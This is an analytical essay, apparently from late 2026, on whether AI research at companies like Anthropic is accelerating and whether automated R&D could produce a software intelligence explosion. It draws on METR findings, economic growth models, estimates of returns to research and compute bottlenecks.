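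This is good evidence of faster progress in mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The test also wasn't completely blind, since the researchers chose their candidate curves after reasoning models had succeeded. Several other upward curves did almost as well as the two lines. The choice of curve affects forecasts, because two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its new speed, while an exponential implies that it will keep speeding up.

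The choice of scale can also create a false acceleration, because stretching the upper end of an index turns a straight line into an upward curve. A sudden bend is better evidence of a real change in speed, because a smooth change of scale doesn't affect the ratio between the speeds just before and just after the bend.

### Revenue and chip prices

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked for signs of a further speed-up. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it roughly on the industry's trend. Both results could be right if Anthropic had been behind the rest of the industry and caught up.

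Todd considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it couldn't keep increasing at that rate. (Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model.) AI might also have learned general skills for long tasks, or made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress tripled. Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible. He thought AI probably hadn't raised researchers' productivity enough to explain the jump.

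Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to fake. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. However, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if each company's growth rate had stayed constant. For example, if one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

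The price of computing power had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Todd expects the price to rise if AI workers become more valuable, because a chip that rents for $2 an hour can run about ten of them. But a rush of new customers for coding agents would also raise the price, even if models were improving no faster than before. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether progress had begun to accelerate, and suggested watching whether the next one or two big models were also above the trend.

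### Anthropic's steeper line

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the ECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen faster since October 2025. METR used the company's version of the ECI and included unreleased models. The website Globaia reports from METR's chart that scores were rising by about 15 points a year before that date and have risen by about 29 a year since. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

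The evidence for a speed-up depends heavily on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a one-off jump at Mythos and no other change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits METR's data quite well. If scores jump by 10 points once and otherwise rise by 15 a year, they gain 25 points in the year of the jump and only 15 in the next, but a forecaster who mistook the jump for a steeper line would expect 25 again.

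METR adds that the index covers only well-specified tasks, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Including other companies' models lowers the speed-up to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, 1.4 is closer to the truth, because some of its gains came from catching up. But if the other companies had tuned their earlier models to these tests, those models' scores were inflated and 1.4 is too low.

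Zvi says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain METR's result. It therefore seems likely that Anthropic's work on this kind of task really has sped up, though how much is uncertain.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

To explain a speed-up, researchers first try to separate the effect of computing power from everything else. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency, or software efficiency, as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If a company can train an equally good model with a third of the computing power, its software efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines the two:

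effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A company that uses four times as much computing power with three times the efficiency has twelve times the effective compute.

Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they estimate how much a model should have improved from extra computing power alone and attribute the rest of the improvement to software, much as economists estimate productivity. The rest can also include the effects of better training data, training aimed at the tests, and errors in the estimate of computing power. Partly for these reasons, estimates of annual growth in efficiency vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3-fold for the first stage of training and estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process.

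The effects of software and computing power are also hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency in the first stage of training grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some software improvements therefore help only when a company has enough computing power to use them.

The method can still give a rough idea of what Anthropic's steeper line implies. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points on the ECI. Applying this to Anthropic requires assuming that its index works the same way and that its training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, in line with the industry's long-run trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

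| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year | 15 | 29 |
| Points from training compute | 10 | 10 |
| Points left for software | 5 | 19 |
| Implied annual growth in software efficiency | 2.2-fold | 19-fold |

On these assumptions, software progress became almost four times as fast, although the overall speed only doubled. If training compute grew just threefold a year, software's contribution still nearly tripled, from about 8 points to 22. An explanation of the doubling therefore has to account for a much larger speedup in software, unless the index overstates Anthropic's progress.

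### What made Anthropic faster?

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but says this number is very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to test the claim:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI, and research compute is the computing power that runs their experiments. For better labour alone to make software progress three to four times as fast, researchers would need to produce about 7 to 12 times as much as they would without AI. That is far above plausible estimates of AI uplift for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 12 times from the newest internal model, according to The Indian Express, but METR considers those informal polls very weak evidence.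 AI's help may have grown enormously within a few months, but it seems more likely that something else also contributed.

Tadepalli suggests computing power for experiments as a possible cause of the acceleration. When researchers can test more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more of this computing power. Counting the increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training models, but experiments can use far more than training does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to final training runs.

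Even with perfect data, there would be no single correct way to divide credit for faster progress between AI and computing power. Suppose that AI doubles researchers' output and the company also doubles its research compute, so that software progress doubles. With AI's contribution alone, progress would be 1.46 times as fast, which gives AI 46% of the gain. With the extra compute alone, progress would be 1.37 times as fast, and adding AI would supply the remaining 63% of the gain. The right calculation depends on the decision it informs. A regulator considering a limit on research compute, for example, would want to know how much progress would slow without the extra compute. If Anthropic bought that compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused that part of the gain.

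Comparing companies suggests that large-scale training in reasoning, rather than coding agents, sped up progress. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that the industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's kept to their earlier pace until late 2025 and then sped up by a similar factor. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. Anthropic's could have the same cause as OpenAI's and have come later. OpenAI also uses coding agents heavily, so if they were the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should have sped up a second time.

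The timing also favours this explanation for the start of Anthropic's speed-up. Large training runs take months, so the models of late 2025 depended on research done around the time of METR's first trial, when AI was still slowing experienced developers down.

METR itself thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later. Both accounts can be right. But if Anthropic's progress has been steady since October 2025, the other causes must have faded at about the rate at which AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. A year of noisy scores can't show that progress was that steady, though. METR also saw internal data that nostalgebraist and Tadepalli did not, so its judgement deserves extra weight.

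Growth in staff and spending is a weaker explanation for the speed-up than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Both were already growing quickly before the speed-up. In a standard model of research, steady growth in staff and computing power produces steady progress, and only faster growth speeds it up.

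### How a steady trend can hide AI's help

The same model shows how AI could be contributing to progress even if the line stays straight. Suppose ideas keep getting harder to find, so an AI company must triple its research effort every year for its software efficiency to triple. For several years it does this by hiring people and buying chips. Then one year it can increase its staff and chips by only half, but AI doubles what its researchers get done. Its research effort still triples (1.5 × 2), and the line stays straight. Without AI, growth in software efficiency would eventually have fallen from 3-fold a year to 1.5-fold.

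An outsider who looked only at the line would miss all of this. The steady WeirdML trend is therefore weak evidence that AI has not contributed, and the steeper trends on the other measures are weak evidence that it has. To interpret either, the outsider needs to know what would have happened without AI.

### What could identify the cause

One approach is to compare progress with the resources that went into it. If software efficiency grows faster while research compute and the number of researchers grow as before, AI becomes a more likely cause. Cunningham and colleagues list what outsiders would need to know, and most of it isn't public.

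| What outsiders need | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimates, mostly for models up to 2024 | Reliable figures for newer models |
| Researchers | Estimates of total staff | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Computing power for experiments | An estimate for OpenAI in 2024 and a few for other developers | Spending over time and by type of research |
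| Computing power for AI that does research | OpenAI's statement that the share for coding grew 100-fold in six months | The share itself |
| AI's part in new discoveries | Self-reports and individual examples | The share of technical advances that AI produced |

A second approach is to compare companies that automate their research at different rates. If AI is the cause, those that automate sooner should speed up sooner, after allowing for the delay before a new model is ready. Benchmark scores for released models are public, but Anthropic's competitors have not published an equivalent to its measure of how much work Claude leads. There are also few leading companies, and they learn from one another, so a company that automates slowly may still benefit from discoveries made by its competitors' AI.

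Companies could also trace improvements to their sources. For each change that improved a new model, a company could record whether a person or an AI had the idea and who ran the experiments, then train a small model without the change to see how much it mattered. This would be the most direct evidence, but it could still mislead. If a person would have had the same idea a week later, the AI saved only a week. And if a person had an idea that nobody would have found time to test without AI, a count of AI-generated ideas would miss AI's help.

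METR saw some of this evidence at Anthropic, including data on software efficiency, records attributing progress to particular staff, and documents about AI's autonomous contributions. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

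Outsiders who relied on Anthropic's own publications would have been misled about how much its AI development had accelerated. METR found that the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

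Companies could publish some useful data while revealing much less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be only opinions, but they would help show whether labour or computing power is holding research back. A company could also publish them without revealing how it trains its models.

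## Would automated research keep speeding itself up?

Whatever sped up Anthropic's progress, that progress could now hold at the new speed or slow down again. It will keep speeding up only if each improvement in AI helps researchers more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find. Economists have a simple model of this process, and estimates from past data put AI fairly close to the borderline between progress that keeps speeding up and progress that doesn't, so frictions that look minor could determine which happens.

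### When each doubling takes less time

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example. An AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas are gone, the two systems need three months to write them, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up, because the number of systems has doubled while the number of papers needed has risen by only half.

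The general version uses software efficiency *S*, which here means how much research AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and research labour *L*:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *L*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

The exponent *a* describes how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.5, the same researchers make progress half as fast once efficiency has quadrupled.

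While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, a company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *L* gives

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(*a* − *b*)

Growth therefore speeds up if *a* is greater than *b*. Researchers usually express this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *a*/*b* is called the returns to research effort. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

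| | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.33 | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 11% less time | Same time | 9% more time |
| Tenth doubling | 2 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| All ten doublings | 37 months | 60 months | 91 months |

An *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion within a few years. In the left-hand column, progress is only about three times as fast after three years.

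An *r* below 1 doesn't rule one out either, because full automation would also bring a one-off jump in speed. Forethought estimates that efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and that adding millions of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. If it falls to one month and *r* is 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but in ten months the company has still made software progress that would have taken two and a half years at the early 2025 pace.

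### Where the estimates of *r* come from

When efficiency and research labour have both grown steadily for years, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay Ho and Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Their central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

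Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a separate estimate and compares it with earlier ones, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Another estimate comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates progress after full automation with computing power held constant.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
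|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Much of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency grew. Tadepalli assumes that research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, one of the previous section's estimates for small models, *r* would be about 0.5. If it grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate, *r* would be about 2.7.

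Chan and colleagues explain that the existing figures could be wrong in either direction. Most of them measure how cheaply a company can train a model, whereas the number of automated researchers it can use depends on how cheaply it can run one. The figures also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so they may credit researchers with gains that came from bigger computers. But most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better scaffolds, which makes *r* look too low. Counting authors is also a crude measure of labour, because it misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas drove the progress.

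Chan and colleagues forecast that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. In their forecast, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is their estimate for today, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress reaches the tenfold speed-up after eight or nine doublings.

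This timing depends on the difference between *a* and *b* as well as their ratio. If *a* is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising because growth models usually assume that *a* is at most 1. Lower values of *a* with the same *r* give much slower acceleration.

| *a* | *b* | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
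|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% as long | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% as long | 44 months |

On the other hand, the calculation starts at today's speed and leaves out the one-off jump in speed from adding millions of AI researchers. That jump would shorten all three times. The calculation also assumes that *r* stays constant. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

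### Computing power for experiments

An AI company has to train models to test its ideas. If its stock of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers will have to share the same number of experiments.

This problem doesn't show up in the estimates of *r* because companies' staff and computing power grew together. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, from the previous section, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both inputs grew equally fast in the past and only labour grows in future, the relevant return is 55% of the measured *r*, so the measured *r* would have to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. Of the central values above, only the one for language models is that high.

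This assumes that labour can replace computing power moderately well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well it does by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, companies use σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments, for example through better experimental design. When σ is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually limits overall progress.

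They collected figures on staff, salaries, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted two versions of the model. In the version that counts raw computing power, σ is 2.58, so researchers and computing power replace each other easily. In the version that counts experiments nearly as large as the company's best models, σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

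The two versions give different results because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs went up, as buyers do when one input can replace the other. But the best models grew so much that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as if they couldn't do without them.

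The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond to the price of those experiments.

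If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu conclude, software alone can produce explosive growth only if ideas get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible. However, they are asking about growth without limit. A shortage of computing power could leave room for a very large speed-up before it stops the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, it is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)):

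| σ | Highest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.9 | About 500 times |

At 30 times the present speed, a company would make two and a half years of progress in a month. So someone who accepts that computing power is a bottleneck could still expect an intelligence explosion, at least in the weaker sense of years of progress in months.

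Much depends on how small a useful experiment can be. Researchers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and millions of automated researchers might find better ways to do this. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. But it reduces the compute needed to train the company's best models by the same factor, so the company will probably train bigger ones, and experiments at that scale will remain just as scarce.

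Gundlach and colleagues found that some software improvements work only at large scale. If most future improvements are like this, better algorithms will help little until a company has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds, as university laboratories do to some extent today.

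The stock of chips is also unlikely to stay fixed. A company with better AI models earns more and can buy more computing power. This loop is already running, though it is slower than the software loop because chips and data centres take time to build. Models of automated research that hold computing power constant omit this loop and may therefore underestimate the acceleration.

### Data and research without a score

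In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to *AI 2027*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a broader case against an explosion. He argues that the scenario is wrong about what slows AI research. Automated research could become many times faster if the only obstacles were writing code and using chips efficiently, but researchers also spend their time looking through data, building intuitions and committing to large training runs on a hunch. AI systems are good at trial and error towards a narrow target, such as a test score, but Lambert doubts that this kind of search would have led anyone to train GPT-3.

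Lambert gives an example from his own work on Tülu 3, an open language model. His team added a small set of artificial examples to teach the model to follow instructions, and found that the examples also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. He also thinks that rapid gains on benchmarks are weak evidence of general progress, because companies pay for training data that looks almost identical to the test questions.

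Lambert expected no obvious acceleration, but METR has since found one at Anthropic. He also asked, as many did in 2025, why AI had made no discoveries despite having memorised so much human knowledge. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, though mathematics is the kind of closed world, with a clear test of success, in which he expected AI to do best. His prediction that people and AI would do research together describes late 2026 well. In a later Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that self-improvement is real and that AI is transforming research jobs, but still expects friction to prevent a rapid takeoff.

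Limits on the supply of data support part of his argument. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the stock of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have addressed this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from those that pass a check. Chan and colleagues think the method suits AI research, where an agent can make a change and quickly see whether a model trains faster. In biology, an agent may have to wait for laboratory work.

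Lambert could be right, and so could Chan and colleagues, because the feedback loop needs only the abilities that make AI software more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems could become superhuman at finding more efficient ways to train models, and so speed up their own development, while improving much more slowly at work that nobody can score. But a narrow system might discover something with broad effects, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

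AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. Efficiency almost doubles, and then progress from this source stops until AI can improve the other process too. An observer who measured *r* during the spurt would get a high value that would soon fall sharply.

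### Work that AI can't take over

Most calculations of *r* assume full automation. If people still have to do some research tasks, Amdahl's law implies that those tasks will limit the pace of research, however many AI researchers there are. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI researchers have to become cheaper fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, and the share of work that only people can do has to shrink fast enough.

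In simpler models, a large number of weak researchers can match a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. In his own model, cheaper AI can't make up for tasks that AI is unable to do.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the human-only share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He calculates from the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still do half the work, one doubling would leave them with 20% and the next with 8%. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computing power.

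On his central estimates, the return is 3.45 for the human-only share and 1.07 for efficiency. Both need to be above 1. Since all the inputs are uncertain, he also drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only efficiency improves too slowly | 37% |
| Only the human share shrinks too slowly | 7% |
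| Both are too slow | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure reflects the ranges he chose and isn't the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. The more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest growth, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% among the fastest fifth. Knowing that growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

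His finding that hard-to-automate tasks are the smaller obstacle is less secure, because it depends on the assumption that only length makes a task hard. Choosing a research question may take a person ten minutes, but an agent with a ten-hour time horizon may still do it badly. The agents in the shadow evaluations had plenty of time and still didn't recognise when to start again. If even 5% of the work is hard for reasons unrelated to its length, a longer time horizon won't automate it, and the human share won't fall below 5%.

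### How long one round takes

A company has to build each improvement into a model before the model can do better research, but the growth formula assumes that the improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. With Chan and colleagues' values, the formula gives about 16 days for the ninth doubling of efficiency, while a large training run can take three months or more.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies how this delay affects the mathematics. He calls the time each round of the feedback loop takes the generation time. Many models of self-improvement predict that AI capability will reach infinity on a finite date. Ord proves that this can't happen if the generation time has a lower limit above zero, however large the gain in each round, because only a finite number of rounds can occur before any date and each adds a finite amount.

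Capability goes to infinity only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, the speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Hardly anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could shorten the rounds without limit.

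However, an intelligence explosion could happen without growth becoming infinite. Suppose each round of research takes three months, and four successive rounds multiply AI's efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. By the end of the year, AI is 1,024 times as efficient, even though no round got shorter. If each round instead doubles efficiency, but the time per round falls from six months to one month, growth rises from fourfold a year to about 4,000-fold.

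Ord finds the second pattern plausible. As AI takes over more of the research, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a high but constant rate, then eventually slows as AI approaches some limit. That limit could be well below the best possible intelligence, for example because the company is using the wrong kind of algorithm. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau may therefore be describing different parts of the same curve.

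A company could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model. It could fine-tune the model or let an agent rewrite its own scaffold in seconds. Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A company could also finish its runs sooner by training more efficiently. But if it uses the whole efficiency gain to save time, the new model will be no more capable than the old one.

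Nobody has good evidence on how far these workarounds can go. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for later training on verifiable tasks. He also warns that measuring returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will explode, because the curve may later follow a different rule.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

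Full automation isn't necessary for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that can apply while people still do part of the research. They multiply three effects:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better software > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They take the third effect, about 6.5, from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. The middle effect must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make a company's research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

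To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave little or no uplift then and use the fourfold uplift Anthropic's staff later reported. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true figure per point is probably lower. An uplift of 2.5, Kwa's central estimate, would give about 6%, and an uplift of 1.5 would give between 2% and 3%.

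On these figures, the loop would have to become roughly two to six times as strong before progress could accelerate without more people or chips. That overlaps with Naam's estimate of five to ten times. But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues think each point is probably worth more than the last, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

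Their threshold is also uncertain. If the return to research were 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 10% per point, just above the upper estimate of 9%. If the return were 0.7, the threshold would be 22%. The calculation suggests that the loop wasn't sustaining itself by mid-2026, but it can't show how close the loop was to doing so.

### Does a better system make better improvements?

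These calculations estimate the strength of the loop from its parts. A more direct test is to let an AI system improve itself and see whether the new version is better at making the next improvement.

AI has already contributed to its own training. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent based on language models, found improvements that cut the training time of such models by 1%. But doubling training efficiency would take about 70 savings of that size, and one saving doesn't show that the next model will find a larger one.

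Later models are better at some of the work of building their successors, as Claude's 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's training-code test shows. But people directed the development of those models, and Anthropic also had more computing power, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from earlier versions of Claude.

METR tested how much more progress AI agents make when more money is spent on them, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where an agent quickly takes the fruit it can reach but can't reach any higher by spending more time.

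This plateau is evidence against the idea that a company could get unlimited progress by running more copies of today's agents. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because a better model might find improvements that today's agents can't. The agents' results also come from a single run on one task, which people had already worked on for a long time. Repeating the test with each new model would show how much the plateau rises, if at all.

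A proper test of recursive improvement needs several rounds, because someone who saw only the first might wrongly predict runaway improvement. Suppose an agent rewrites its own scaffold and its success rate on research tasks rises from 40% to 50%. The new version raises it to 55%, and the next to 57.5%. The agent has improved itself three times, but each gain is half the previous one, and if that pattern continues, the success rate will never pass 60%.

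The test also needs a comparison with the original agent. If the original could have found all three improvements with the same total budget, the gains came from searching for longer, and the improved versions were no better at improving agents. The final score should also come from new tasks, since an agent can rewrite its scaffold to suit the tasks it has practised on.

Rewriting a scaffold leaves the underlying model unchanged, so even steady gains over many rounds would not test the most important loop, in which each model improves the next. To test that loop, a company would have to have each model design the next one's training, with the same computing power each time, and compare the gains. Using small models would make this affordable, but the company would then have to check whether the result also holds for large ones.

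## What observations would tell the rival views apart?

Better tests of self-improvement would settle little if each camp could explain away any result. Toner and colleagues encountered this problem at the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, where experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed automated research for a day and a half. Participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four such models and doubt that new data will show in advance which is right. Some observations would still distinguish the models much better than others, but outsiders can make few of these observations today.

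### Four models of automation

In the explosion model, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive than people alone would. As AI takes over more of the work, research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. Some tasks resist automation for a while, but faster progress soon produces AI that can do them, and people's part in the research shrinks towards nothing. The fizzle model starts the same way, and AI may even take over nearly all the research. But its discoveries don't improve AI enough to keep the gains compounding, so capabilities level off fairly early.

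In the bottleneck model, AI takes over coding and experiments, for example, but doesn't learn to devise new research programmes. The people who devise them then limit the pace of progress, which stays manageable. In the expanding-work model, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. Once agents write the code, for instance, someone may have to design measures of success that the agents can't cheat. Progress could be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

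All four models allow AI to take over coding first and to speed up research for a while, so the evidence from late 2026, including Anthropic's faster progress, fits all of them. Different models could also be right about the same company at different times. If a lack of research judgement holds AI back until 2029, and AI then acquires that judgement, the bottleneck model would be right about the years before 2029 and the explosion model might be right about the years after.

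### How each camp explains contrary evidence

Toner and colleagues give two examples of evidence that both camps can accept without changing their minds. One is that the best models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress could blame the software that connects the model to the computer, and predict that models would quickly get better at using computers once that software improved.

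The second example is the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. People who expect fast progress argue that each newly automated task speeds up the automation of the rest. People who expect slow progress reply that the tasks AI has learned so far are unusually easy to describe and grade. If they are right, rapid progress on those tasks will just bring AI sooner to harder ones, where progress will stall.

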